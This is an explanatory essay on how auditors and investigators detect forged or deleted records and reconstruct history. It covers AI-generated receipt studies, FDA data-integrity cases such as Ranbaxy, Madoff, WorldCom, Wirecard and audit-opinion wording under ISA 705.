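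The reviewers correctly identified an alteration in only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%). All 14 involved numbers that disagreed, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement. None involved the page's appearance. The reviewers thought the background of some savings statements looked odd, but the genuine statements had the same background.

Reviewers had more trouble comparing documents than comparing parts of one document. They noticed a real problem in 9 of the 23 judgements on files that contradicted themselves, but in only 5 of the 78 on files that contradicted only other papers from the same applicant. They noticed no real problems in the 31 files without a known contradiction. No reviewer mentioned that the bookmarks in some pay slips still contained the original owner's name, though their software may not have displayed bookmarks.

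This is a very small study, and its authors work for a company that develops tools to detect forged documents. The reviewers each earned $25 or $30 for checking more than 40 files. The test included no genuine files, so it didn't measure how often the reviewers would have accused an honest applicant. The researchers also knowingly left in the contradictions, which a more careful forger would remove, and the reviewers didn't call the bank, as more careful ones would.

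Sampling is much less effective when auditors fail to recognise forgeries. Suppose that 5% of a firm's documents are false and an auditor recognises only one forgery in ten. The auditor then has a 26% chance of noticing at least one forgery in a sample of 59, compared with 95% if they recognised every forgery. Reaching 95% would take a sample of 598, and even that assumes that every forgery is equally easy to recognise.

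Suspicion makes people catch more fakes but can also make them reject genuine documents. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 members of the public photographs of the kind used in consumer disputes. Participants knew that some might be AI-generated, and half of the photographs each person saw were real. Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two best generators.

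They were particularly suspicious of receipts and other written records. They missed 29% of the fakes and called 51% of the genuine ones fake. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, these rates would produce about 5,150 alerts, only 71 of them for actual fakes. Auditors would presumably be less suspicious if they expected nearly all the documents to be genuine, but they would then miss more fakes.

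The four AI models that Tan and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake. They never flagged a genuine photograph as fake, but they missed between 42% and 68% of the fakes. An alert from one of these models would therefore have been a good reason to investigate, but a pass would have been much weaker evidence that a photograph was genuine.

AI models can do better when a forgery contains a mistake they can find by calculation. In *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 30 people and five AI models judged 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 genuine ones. People were good at noticing visual oddities, but the best models detected more of the fakes because they checked the sums. The image generator had produced plausible prices that did not add up to the printed total. One of the other models caught nearly every fake but also rejected 90% of the genuine receipts. Checking sums is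 easy and worth doing, but a forger can also check them and correct any errors.

Editing a genuine document avoids many of these mistakes. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a study in which an AI image model replaced small areas, such as a date or a total, on receipts and forms. People identified the fakes correctly only 50.1% of the time.

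Identity documents may be harder to forge convincingly. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) found that publicly available image generators could imitate the general look of these documents but failed to reproduce their structure and the features that forensic experts check. An invoice or a test report usually has no such features, so this finding is only mildly reassuring for an auditor.

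Accountants disagree about how serious a problem AI-generated receipts are. In a survey by a payment software vendor, about a third of accountants admitted they would not recognise one, according to Accounting Today's *32% admit they cannot recognize AI-generated fake receipts*. A practitioner quoted in ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* had yet to see one that would "genuinely fool me". But people don't know about the fakes that have fooled them, so neither is good evidence of how many go undetected.

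Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of tech policy, has suggested that auditors may need to be present when a firm generates important evidence, according to City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*. This could help with next year's test of the leak alarms, but the auditor has to compare the report of last year's test with other records of that test.

### How drug regulators look for deleted and repeated tests

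Drug regulators have long dealt with companies that keep favorable test results and discard the rest. A drug company tests samples from each batch in its own laboratory and may sell the batch only if the samples pass. FDA inspectors are not present for these tests, so they depend largely on the laboratory's records.

The most tempting abuse is "testing into compliance", in which a company keeps testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a bad batch has a 20% chance of passing any one test. If the laboratory can run the test five times and report only a pass, the batch's chance of passing rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Auditors use the same formula for sampling, but here each extra test helps the company. The reported result is genuine, so a test of existence would find nothing wrong with it, and the inspector has to discover the earlier failures.

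Laboratory machines often keep their own records, so an inspector can compare the number of runs stored on a machine with the number in the official reports. The inspector can also look for samples that technicians ran under a name such as "test" or "trial". If the machine ran twelve samples on Tuesday and the laboratory reported eight, the inspector can ask about the other four, some of which may have been routine equipment checks. The machine's clock can show whether the laboratory ran the reported samples before or after the others.

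The FDA has found many of these practices. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2018), it has sent an increasing number of warning letters about unreliable data since 2014. The letters describe unofficial tests, discarded results, unreported failures, and batch records signed by people who had not done the review. Some records described work that nobody had done. In some cases, the change log was off during the inspection. An inspector who read only the final reports would miss much of this.

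The case of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, shows how long it can take to establish what happened. GaBI Online's *Ranbaxy pays US$500 million to resolve US litigation* dates the US investigation to 2008, after the company failed to correct manufacturing violations at its Dewas and Paonta Sahib plants to the FDA's satisfaction. The problems included incomplete testing records and an inadequate stability programme, in which a company tests stored samples at set intervals to find out how long a drug keeps.

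When a laboratory has to run tests on a schedule, an inspector can check the dates on its reports against the testing machine's records. A laboratory that missed its tests at three, six and nine months could run all three on one afternoon and write the scheduled dates on the reports. Each report would look normal, but the machine would have recorded three runs on the same day.

In 2008 the FDA restricted imports of Ranbaxy's products and warned that the company had falsified information in its drug applications, according to RAPS's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Felony Charges*. Early in 2009 the agency stopped reviewing applications for drugs made at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib site, again alleging false data. The FDA could therefore refuse to rely on the results without first working out which were false.

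The government also had help from an insider. Eban's *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (2013) reports that a court unsealed a whistleblower's lawsuit on the day Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty. The law firm Wiley's *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers* describes a civil complaint, which the government later joined, alleging that Ranbaxy regularly falsified data and sold drugs whose strength, purity or quality differed from their specifications. The case therefore doesn't clearly show what inspectors can find on their own.

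Ranbaxy's subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013, five years after the import restrictions. According to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), it admitted making and distributing adulterated drugs from the two plants, failing to file required reports, and making material false statements to the FDA. The company paid $500 million in all. The admissions are much stronger evidence than the civil complaint, which Ranbaxy settled without a trial.

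By then, a court-approved agreement signed in 2012 already required the company to have an outside expert review its plants and audit its data, and to withdraw any application that had used false data. An ordinary auditor who finds deleted tests can't make the firm pay for a search of everything else the same laboratory produced.

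## Rebuilding a history when the records are false or lost

An auditor who proves that a log is false still doesn't know what a true log would have contained. Forensic reconstruction means working out what happened from surviving evidence and outside sources when the main records are false or lost. It can take years, so it usually happens only when somebody badly needs the answer, such as customers trying to recover their money from a bankrupt firm. Many of its accounting methods come from tax investigators, who often deal with people who kept no proper books.

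### The order of the work

Suppose the auditor of the cold-storage company has established that a manager rewrote the log for the night of the compressor failure. To find out what happened, an investigator should first secure the surviving evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. For example, security video that the system overwrites after 30 days should be secured before a paper archive. The investigator copies hard drives and works on the copies, because opening a file can change its metadata. The investigator also records who handed over each item and when.

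The investigator should next list every party that may hold a trace, including those that don't realise they have one. Besides the repair company, the supermarket and the electricity company, the list might include the firm's insurer and its previous auditor, whose working papers may contain an old copy of the log. The investigator should write to all of them early, because many organisations delete old data on a schedule.

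The investigator then puts the traces into a timeline, noting the source of each entry and the clock that timed it. Suppose the site's power use drops at 1:10 a.m., the repair company logs a call at 2:05, and its engineer arrives at 3:20. According to the firm's log, a technician found the compressor running normally at 3:00. Before calling this a contradiction, the investigator has to check the clocks, since a meter not adjusted for summer time would be an hour off.

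Reconciling the sources means matching each item in one with an item in another, then investigating whatever is left over. It helps to decide beforehand what counts as a match, such as the same amount within three days, because someone who wants two records to agree can usually find a way to make them.

Last, the investigator grades each finding by how strong its evidence is. The compressor failure has strong support because two outside companies recorded signs of it separately. The temperature that night may come only from an old copy of the firm's own log, and the claim that the manager ordered staff to keep quiet may come only from one technician's memory. These grades determine how firmly the auditor can word the report. Without them, a reader may think every finding is as certain as the best-supported one.

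### Choosing an accounting method

The best proof that a figure is wrong is a specific transaction, such as an invoice for goods that the customer never received. Agents of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) prefer this direct proof, which is the hardest for a taxpayer to refute, according to JD Supra's *IRS agents use methods of proof*. When agents can't identify the sources of income, they work out the total indirectly from how the taxpayer used the money. The IRS says the courts have accepted several such methods.

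The bank-deposit method estimates a year's income from bank deposits. The investigator adds up the deposits and subtracts any that aren't income, such as loans, gifts and transfers between accounts. The US Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* quotes a court judgment that calls this step "purification". The method suits a business that banks most of its income and pays most of its expenses by cheque, according to Houston Community College's *Chapter 6 lecture summary*.

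When cash never reaches a bank, investigators can instead use the net-worth method, which compares what a person owned, minus debts, at the start and end of a year. If a manager's net worth rose by $600,000 and living costs came to $300,000, about $900,000 must have come from somewhere. If the manager's salary and other known income were $400,000, the remaining $500,000 needs an explanation. The manager may claim to have saved it as cash in earlier years, so the investigator needs good evidence of the manager's net worth at the start of the year.

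An auditor can estimate the stock held on a given date by working backward or forward from a reliable count. Suppose an auditor counts 900 pallets in the cold store on 31 March, and customers' records show that they have delivered 2,500 pallets and collected 2,700 since 31 December. The store should have held 1,100 pallets at the end of December (900 + 2,700 − 2,500), so a firm that reported 1,400 has 300 to explain. Working forward from an old count uses the same arithmetic, as in the earlier search for missing pallets. Either calculation is only as accurate as the record of movements. An unrecorded theft of 50 pallets in February, for example, would make the December estimate 50 too low.

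Tracing cash means following a payment from one account to the next. It is the right method for finding out where money went, or whether a customer's payment came from the customer. For example, a firm might lend money to a friendly company, which sends it back as payment for imaginary goods. Both bank statements would look normal, but tracing the payment would show that the money came from the firm. Tracing is less conclusive once stolen and legitimate money have mixed in one account, because nobody can tell which dollars left first. Investigators must then apply a convention, such as first in, first out.

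### A bank-deposit calculation

Suppose a firm reports revenue of $6.0 million and an auditor wants to know how much of it the bank records support.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Total deposits | 5.2 |
| Minus transfers between the firm's own accounts | −0.6 |
| Minus loans | −0.4 |
| Plus customers' cash that the firm spent without banking it | +0.3 |
| Revenue with support | 4.5 |
| Reported revenue | 6.0 |
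| Gap | 1.5 |

The auditor subtracts transfers from the total deposits because the same money would otherwise count twice, and loans because the firm has to repay them. Suppliers' receipts show the firm's cash spending. The auditor shouldn't add any of that cash that the firm withdrew from the bank, since it was already counted when it was deposited.

Timing may explain part of the gap. A firm records a sale when it earns the money, even if the customer pays the following year. This firm's books show that its receivables, the amounts customers owe it, rose by $0.2 million during the year. If those debts are real, the gap shrinks to $1.3 million. But an invented sale would also increase receivables in the books. Until customers confirm what they owe, the unsupported revenue is $1.3 million to $1.5 million, or 22% to 25% of the total.

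Even the lower figure is a problem for the firm. If revenue was $6.0 million and receivables rose by $0.2 million, customers paid $5.8 million during the year, but the auditor can find only $4.5 million. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an account at another bank that the auditor hasn't seen. The firm should be able to prove easily that such an account exists.

Tax investigators use the same arithmetic to catch people who understate their income. The US Tax Court presumes that money in a taxpayer's account is taxable income unless the taxpayer proves otherwise, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Bank deposits analysis upheld*. If a firm is suspected of inflating its revenue, this presumption would work in its favor, because every unexplained deposit would add to the supported figure. The auditor should therefore ask for evidence that the deposits came from customers.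 If $0.5 million turned out to be the firm's own money returned by a friendly company, the supported revenue would fall to $4.0 million.

### Madoff's customer accounts

Bernard Madoff ran a New York brokerage that traded shares on its own account and claimed to invest money for customers. Federal agents arrested him on 11 December 2008 for running a Ponzi scheme, in which a firm pays its older investors with money from newer ones. Four days later, Irving Picard became the trustee for the firm's liquidation. His team had to find out how much each customer had paid in and withdrawn, and whether any of the trades on their statements had taken place.

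The cash was easier to reconstruct because banks had their own records of it. For *Expert Report of Lisa M. Collura* (2019), Collura and her team of forensic accountants reviewed more than 90 bank and brokerage accounts and found that customers' money had passed mainly through three of them. The statements for the last ten years showed about 225,000 deposits and withdrawals, and the accountants matched 99% of these to bank records. Most of the rest were withdrawals for which no copy of the cheque survived. Only 13 had no match in the available bank records.

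The customers' statements were accurate about cash but false about investments. Collura saw billions of dollars come in from customers and go back out to them, but no payments for shares on their behalf.

The bank records went back only to December 1998. For earlier years, the accountants had handwritten ledgers in which Madoff's staff noted daily cash movements. Collura first tested the ledgers for years when bank records existed. She took about 4,700 customer transactions dated at month-ends and matched over 99% to both the ledgers and the bank records. She then used the ledgers to check about 5,000 month-end transactions from December 1990 to November 1998, and matched about 94%. Relying on the earlier ledgers assumes that staff kept ledgers the same way in both periods. An office notebook dated 1983 supports this assumption because it gives instructions for filling in ledgers with the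 same columns.

*Expert Report of Bruce G. Dubinsky* (Dubinsky, 2024), by another forensic accountant working for the trustee, checked the trades by comparing the customers' statements with records from the clearing organisations that settle trades between brokers. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) normally keeps an electronic record of the shares a US broker holds. Dubinsky looked at the holdings on 31 October each year from 2002 to 2008. DTC's records showed the shares that Madoff's own trading business held in the same companies, but not the customers' supposed shares. On 31 October 2005, the firm held 20 of a particular stock-index option, while the customers' statements showed 658,342.

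Madoff's staff had also forged DTC reports. One, dated 30 November 2006, listed about 8.6 million AT&T shares when DTC's actual figure was 4,378. The file's metadata showed a creation date of 19 December.

DTC's records were available only from 2002, so Dubinsky also compared the supposed trades with historical market data. Between 2000 and 2008, 496 of the share trades on customers' statements had prices outside the day's trading range. Madoff's staff had divided these among many customers, producing nearly 100,000 false entries. More than 7,000 trades supposedly settled on a single Saturday in January 2000, when the markets were closed. One statement from June 1980 recorded the purchase of 761 preferred shares in the insurer Aetna on a day when none traded on the open market.

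The order of account numbers exposed another forgery. In 1992 the SEC was investigating Avellino & Bienes, a firm that collected money from investors and placed it with Madoff. The firm owed its investors about $400 million, but its accounts with Madoff showed only $364 million. Madoff's staff created an extra account showing $65.9 million in gains from trades going back to November 1989. They normally numbered accounts in the order they opened them, and this one's number fell between those of accounts opened in May and September 1992, so it could not have held any trades in 1989.

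Madoff had bought some Treasury bills (short-term government debt) with customers' money, so Dubinsky also had to check whether these were the bills on the customers' statements. If they were, part of the investment business was genuine. He found that 71% of the bills on the statements had a different maturity date from any that the firm held in the relevant accounts. Among the rest, only 20 transactions had the same purchase and sale dates as the firm's trades, and in each case the statements showed more bills than the firm had traded. He concluded that none matched. Comparing quantities is a strict test, because a real purchase that covered only some of the customers' bills would also fail it. However, Collura found that the firm had bought the bills to earn interest on spare cash, not for any particular customer.

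Some customers' representatives still disputed the reconstruction. According to BusinessLIVE (2018), Helen Chaitman, a lawyer for former customers, had been seeking access to 30 million documents from Madoff's offices since 2016, hoping to find records linking customers' cash to real securities. Dubinsky reports that the trustee's lawyers did not limit his own access. Both experts worked for the trustee's side, so letting opponents search the same archive would have been a useful check.

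The date when the fraud began is less certain than the fraud itself. Madoff dated it to 1992 in his guilty plea, whereas prosecutors at the 2014 trial of five of his aides said there had never been any trading. Dubinsky found no evidence of real trades for customers as far back as the 1970s. The support for that conclusion gets weaker with each earlier period:

| Period | Main evidence that the trades were false | What it leaves open |
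|---|---|---|
| 2002–2008 | Clearing records | Very little |
| December 1998–2001 | Bank records with no payments for shares | Payments from an account nobody found |
| December 1990–November 1998 | Handwritten cash ledgers | Payments between the month-ends that Collura checked |
| 1970s–1990 | Impossible trades and a former employee's guilty plea | Trades that were possible but may also be false |

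### WorldCom's accounts

The American telephone company WorldCom had real customers and a real network, so investigators could find actual business activity beneath the false entries. In June 2002 the company announced that it had wrongly recorded $3.9 billion of running costs as assets, which made its profits look larger. Most of these costs were fees for using other companies' telephone lines. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy less than a month later.

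A committee of three new directors investigated how the fraud had happened. In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) write that supporting records were often missing or disorganized, and that papers in one storage room were spilling from boxes onto the floor. The investigators restored server backups, copied the hard drives of about 50 people, and reviewed nearly two million pages. They also collected 1.2 million emails and interviewed more than 120 current and former employees.

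WorldCom's system recorded 13.5 million entries in 2001 alone, too many for the committee to check. The committee looked for large, round and late entries, as auditors do when they search a journal, and followed the leads it found. It warned that its work was not an audit and that it could not vouch for transactions it had not discussed. It put the false or unsupported entries at more than $9 billion.

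Corrected accounts took much longer. Robert Blakely, who became chief financial officer in April 2003, hoped to finish by July, but his team needed nearly that long to find out how big the job was, according to CFO magazine. They decided to rebuild the accounts from scratch, starting with the billing systems. They recalculated all the revenue, matched customers' payments again, and then rebuilt the income statements. They also went back over acquisitions from as early as 1992. Some entries were documented only by a Post-it note, and the team had to track down other papers that the FBI had taken.

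About 1,500 people worked on the restatement at its peak in late 2003, including some 600 from the accounting firm Deloitte and 200 to 300 from KPMG, the company's auditor. They made more than three million new or revised entries, and the work cost $365 million. The team still missed a court deadline in February 2004. The evening before the board was due to sign the accounts in March, staff found two tax errors that affected about 100 of the 192 pages, and a small group worked through the night to correct them.

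The team could start from the billing systems because the falsification had mostly happened higher up. CFO reports that fewer than 50 people were directly involved, mainly at the Mississippi headquarters, where staff combined figures from the operating units and changed the totals. Managers in those units were surprised at how well the rest of the company seemed to be doing. An investigator can often save a lot of work by finding the lowest level of records that the people responsible had no need to touch. Madoff's customers had no such underlying records for their trades, because the trades had never taken place.

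The restated accounts reduced WorldCom's pre-tax income for 2000 and 2001 by $74.4 billion, according to MCI (2004), as the company was by then known. This total is larger than the fraud because it includes about $59.8 billion in write-downs of assets such as the network and the value of acquired businesses. The write-downs depend on estimates of what those assets were worth, and another team might reasonably have reached different figures. Correcting the line costs accounted for only $4.8 billion.

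The committee and the restatement also left gaps. MCI restated its accounts for 2000 and 2001, although the committee had traced the first false entries to 1999. The committee could not interview Bernard Ebbers, the former chief executive, or Scott Sullivan, the former finance chief, and Arthur Andersen's auditors refused to cooperate. Sullivan had told others that Ebbers knew about the false treatment of line costs, but the committee had no direct evidence that he did. A jury convicted Ebbers of fraud in 2005, after Sullivan pleaded guilty and testified against him. Unlike the committee, the court could compel witnesses to answer under oath.

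### What leaves a trace and what does not

Reconstruction works best for money that entered or left the firm and for events that involved an outsider. Decisions made inside the firm are much harder to recover. WorldCom's accountants could post entries worth hundreds of millions of dollars on a spoken instruction, which investigators can learn about only if someone who heard it talks. A manager who gives orders by email may therefore look more to blame than one who gives them in person.

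Intent leaves even less evidence, so investigators have to infer it from patterns. WorldCom's false adjustments kept its reported line costs close to 42% of revenue, when the real figure was typically above 50%. The company made many of these adjustments in the weeks after a quarter ended. This pattern would be hard to explain as a series of mistakes, but it does not show which executives knew.

A test that never took place leaves no trace, which is a particular problem for an audit of past safety work. Missing evidence is informative only if some working source would have recorded the event. DTC's records were strong evidence against Madoff because they did contain his firm's real holdings. Similarly, if the alarm-monitoring company logged other tests at the cold store but has no signals from 3 March, the test that day probably never happened. A technician's claim to have looked over the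 ammonia pipes is harder to check, because doing so would have sent no signal. Reconstruction also can't show what result a missing test would have given.

### When the surviving records are a biased sample

Records rarely disappear at random. Managers destroy the ones that embarrass them, and a basement flood destroys only what the firm kept there. An investigator who treats the surviving records as typical may rebuild a history that is wrong in a predictable direction.

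Suppose the cold-storage company had 200 incidents, 50 of them serious. Somebody has removed most of the serious reports, and only 10 of them survive, along with 120 of the 150 minor ones. The investigator knows from the numbering that there were 200 reports, and finds that 7.7% of the 130 surviving reports are serious. If the investigator assumes the same percentage for the missing reports, the estimate will be about 15 serious incidents in all, less than a third of the true number.

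Without other evidence, the investigator can safely say only that there were between 10 and 80 serious incidents, depending on how many of the 70 missing reports described one. An independent list, such as the insurer's claims, could narrow that range.

The investigator should also check whether the missing records have anything in common, such as a date, a customer or the person who kept them. In Madoff's case, the unmatched 1% after 1998 is a minor concern. Collura assumed she could have matched most of it if copies of the cheques had survived, and the overall picture would barely change if she was wrong. The gaps before 1998 are more uneven. Customers' statements showed about $112 million in month-end withdrawals that did not appear in the ledgers, and $106 million of this came from two customers' accounts, so the 94% match rate across all customers is a poor guide to what those two withdrew.

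Old records are also more likely to be missing than recent ones, which can make a fraud seem to begin when the good records do. At an early meeting with investors, Picard reported no evidence of purchases for customers in the previous 13 years, according to the Associated Press' *Burned Madoff Investors Get Update on Case*. Dubinsky later used older statements and market prices to extend the finding back to the 1970s. He had hardly any comparable evidence for the 1960s, when the business was already taking investors' money, so his starting date may only be when the surviving records begin.

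## What the auditor may conclude when records are false or missing

Even a good reconstruction usually leaves part of the history unknown, and the auditor must still write a conclusion. For financial audits, ISA 705 sets the international rules for wording it, and AS 3105 sets the rules for companies listed in the United States. An auditor who can't give a clean opinion can give a qualified or adverse one, decline to give an opinion, or sometimes resign.

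### Choosing an opinion

An unmodified opinion, which Americans call unqualified, states that the accounts are fair in all material respects. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, published by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, bases the other opinions on two judgements. The auditor decides whether the evidence shows that the accounts are wrong or is too thin to show that they are right, and then how far the problem spreads through the accounts.

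| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor can't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is pervasive if it extends beyond particular items in the accounts, or if the items it affects make up a substantial part of the whole. Suppose a company runs five cold stores, and a fire destroys the sales records of the smallest, which earns 6% of the company's revenue. If no other evidence supports those sales, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion. If the fire destroyed the records of all five stores, the auditor would probably issue a disclaimer of opinion, which states that the auditor can't give one. If the auditor proved that the company had invented most of its sales, the opinion would be adverse.

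An auditor may qualify an opinion because of a known misstatement or because evidence is missing, and the wording has to show which. Auditors write "except for the effects of" an item when they know it was wrong, and "except for the possible effects of" when they couldn't find out whether it was. They may not write "subject to" instead, because the standard-setters consider it too weak.

PCAOB's *AS 3105* does not let an auditor use a disclaimer to avoid accusing a client. An auditor who believes that the accounts materially break the accounting rules must give a qualified or adverse opinion, and one who disclaims for lack of evidence must still report any other reservations about the accounts. For example, an auditor who disclaims because a firm has lost one division's records must still report a known fraud in another division.

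An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't say in the same report that a single item, such as the cash balance, is correct. The PCAOB thinks that such "piecemeal opinions" tend to overshadow the disclaimer, and for the same reason it tells auditors not to list the tests they performed. These rules protect investors who read quickly, but they keep out findings that would be useful in an audit of past conduct. A board that wants to know whether a series of alarm tests took place would do better to ask for a conclusion on each test than for one opinion on all of them.

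Auditors can give different opinions on different years. In one of the PCAOB's examples, an auditor was appointed too late to watch a stock count at the start of the earlier year. The auditor disclaims an opinion on that year's profits and cash flows, which depend on the opening stock, but accepts the balance sheet at the end of the year and all of the following year's accounts.

### When the firm causes the gap

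A scope limitation occurs when the auditor cannot obtain evidence needed for the conclusion. It may result from events outside the firm's control, such as the authorities seizing its books, or from the timing of the audit. Managers may also cause it, for example by refusing to let the auditor write to a customer. Under ISA 705, being unable to perform a particular test doesn't count as a scope limitation if the auditor can get enough evidence in another way.

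When managers restrict the auditor's work, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor must tell the board and look for other evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw if that is legal and practicable, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under a simpler rule in the US standard, auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client significantly restricts their work.

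Withdrawal is a strong protest, but outsiders may learn only that the firm has changed auditors. Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any misstatements that would have affected the opinion. The auditor may also have a legal duty to inform regulators or shareholders. An auditor who has nearly finished can instead complete what work is possible, publish a disclaimer that explains the restriction, and then resign, which seems better for outsiders.

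IRBA lists destroyed records among the circumstances beyond a firm's control, but a firm can also destroy its records deliberately. In both cases, the auditor may disclaim an opinion, because the type of opinion depends on how much of the accounts the missing records affect, not on who caused the loss. A manager who expects an adverse opinion therefore has some reason to destroy the records. The auditor must explain why the evidence was unavailable, so readers may learn that the destruction was deliberate. The auditor may also have to assess the risk of fraud as higher for the rest of the audit.

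### "It did not happen" and "we could not tell"

An auditor who finds no trace of an event can report this in several ways that are easily confused. Suppose a former employee claims that ammonia leaked at the cold store one night in May, and the auditor finds no record of it.

An auditor checking for a past leak can say "it did not happen" only if some source, such as the alarm-monitoring company's log, would almost certainly have recorded a leak and shows none. If the auditor looked in places where a leak might have left a trace but could have missed it, the auditor can say "we found no sign of it." If the log for May is missing and nobody else was in a position to notice a leak, the auditor can say only "we could not tell."

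The next table is based on a 50% prior probability that the leak happened and on the assumption that the auditor would never find a trace of a leak that hadn't happened.

| Chance that the search would have found a real leak | Probability of a leak after finding nothing | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | "It did not happen" |
| 50% | 33% | "We found no sign of it" |
| 5% | 49% | "We could not tell" |

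An auditor could write "We found no sign of it" after any of these searches, so a reader can't judge how much weight to give the statement without knowing where the auditor looked and what was unavailable. A reader who wants good news can also easily take it to mean "it did not happen".

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company once worth more than Deutsche Bank on the stock market, made an inconclusive investigation sound much more reassuring than it was. The company claimed to do much of its business through partner firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed payments for customers Wirecard had sent them. Wirecard recorded these customers' fees as its own revenue. After the *Financial Times* questioned whether the revenue was real, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate the years 2016 to 2018.

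According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), KPMG received contracts with the partners, the partners' own statements of what they owed, and screenshots of transaction volumes. It did not get the transaction data, the partners' contracts with the customers, or bank statements for the trust accounts that supposedly held much of the proceeds. The only evidence that about €1 billion had gone into those accounts was letters from the trustee, who had since ended the relationship and stopped answering Wirecard's questions. KPMG could match a further €85 million to bank statements from Wirecard's own banking subsidiary, so it had bank evidence for less than 8% of the total.

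KPMG also compared the partners' statements with their contracts, and could do so at least partly for about 75% of the revenue. The comparison tested whether the figures followed from the contracts, but it could not show that any customer had paid, because a forger can easily make a statement agree with a contract.

Other details should have worried readers. Wirecard told KPMG that nobody had taken formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners before 2018. On 23 April 2020, the day before KPMG stopped accepting evidence, Wirecard's auditor, EY, supplied minutes for 2016 and 2017. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, but KPMG did not check the authenticity of documents that arrived so late. KPMG had also asked managers for a final written representation and never received one.

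KPMG concluded that it could "neither make a statement that the revenues exist" nor state that they did not, and called this an "obstacle to the investigation". According to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*, EY saw a draft of KPMG's report and warned Wirecard that KPMG could not account for about half of the company's revenue and all of its operating profit.

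On 28 April, Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery had been found. The chief executive, Markus Braun, told journalists there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances", according to the NZ Herald. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) went further and claimed that the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 "have been verified" to the standard of an annual audit. But KPMG had said explicitly that it was not giving an audit opinion.

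On 18 June 2020, seven weeks after the report came out, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from trust accounts in Asia. It collapsed a week later, and all the financial documents for those accounts turned out to be forgeries, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

Braun has been on trial in Munich with two other former managers since December 2022. He denies the charges and says the partner business was real but others stole the proceeds. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said there was no indication that the business had existed or that the theft Braun alleges had taken place, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). One of the other defendants has confirmed the main charges. The court has not yet given a verdict and expects to do so on 14 January 2027, according to Boursorama's *Scandale Wirecard : jugement attendu le 14 janvier*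 and Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026).

KPMG used accurate wording and did not accept the trustee's letters as proof. But readers may have taken "neither exist nor do not exist" to mean an even chance, and a firm with €1 billion in a bank should be able to produce the missing kind of evidence quickly. KPMG had also received more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and its unfinished analysis had raised no significant doubts about their authenticity. If the judge is right and his view covers that month, those records described business that never took place.

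### The US Defense Department

Auditors at the US Defense Department have found evidence missing every year, though no one needed to hide it. The department had its first full audit in 2018 and has never received a clean opinion. The audit for the 2026 financial year, announced on 16 November 2026, was its ninth failure. The auditors gave no opinion because they couldn't get enough evidence to judge whether the accounts were reliable, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers*.

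A disclaimer, which newspapers call a failed audit, does not establish whether money was stolen. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* reports that the Pentagon has about 149 financial management systems, some of which rely on 50-year-old computer code. Those systems are a likelier explanation than theft for most of the missing evidence, but a department that can't trace its own transactions is also poorly placed to notice theft.

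Auditors can find definite errors even in accounts on which they give no opinion. *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row* (Noury, 2025) reports that the Pentagon left a worldwide pool of spare parts for the Joint Strike Fighter out of its 2025 accounts. The auditors called the omission a material misstatement but could not say how large it was, because the Pentagon had no reliable data on whether the parts existed, whether the list of them was complete, or what they were worth.

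Some parts of the department do pass. A Reuters report in The Straits Times says that 14 of 25 separate entities received clean opinions for 2026, up from 11 the year before, and that these entities hold 56% of the assets. UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year* counts 12 so far, with four more expected by February 2027, and says the share of assets will reach 56% only after those four arrive. The higher count may therefore include opinions that auditors had not yet issued. These opinions don't break the rule against piecemeal opinions, because each covers an entity with its own accounts and its own report. They also show that the problem is uneven across the department, which the overall disclaimer does not show.

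Congress has given the Defense Department until the end of 2028 to obtain a clean opinion. A listed company would probably have lost its investors long before its ninth disclaimer in a row, but the department does not depend on investors.

### The Boeing door plug

Safety investigators face the same problem as auditors when a record is missing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening for an emergency exit that the airline doesn't need. Four bolts are supposed to stop it from sliding upward and coming loose.

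The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered the plug but not the bolts. The bolt holes lacked the damage expected if the plug had torn loose with the bolts in place. The NTSB concluded that all four bolts were missing before the plug moved.

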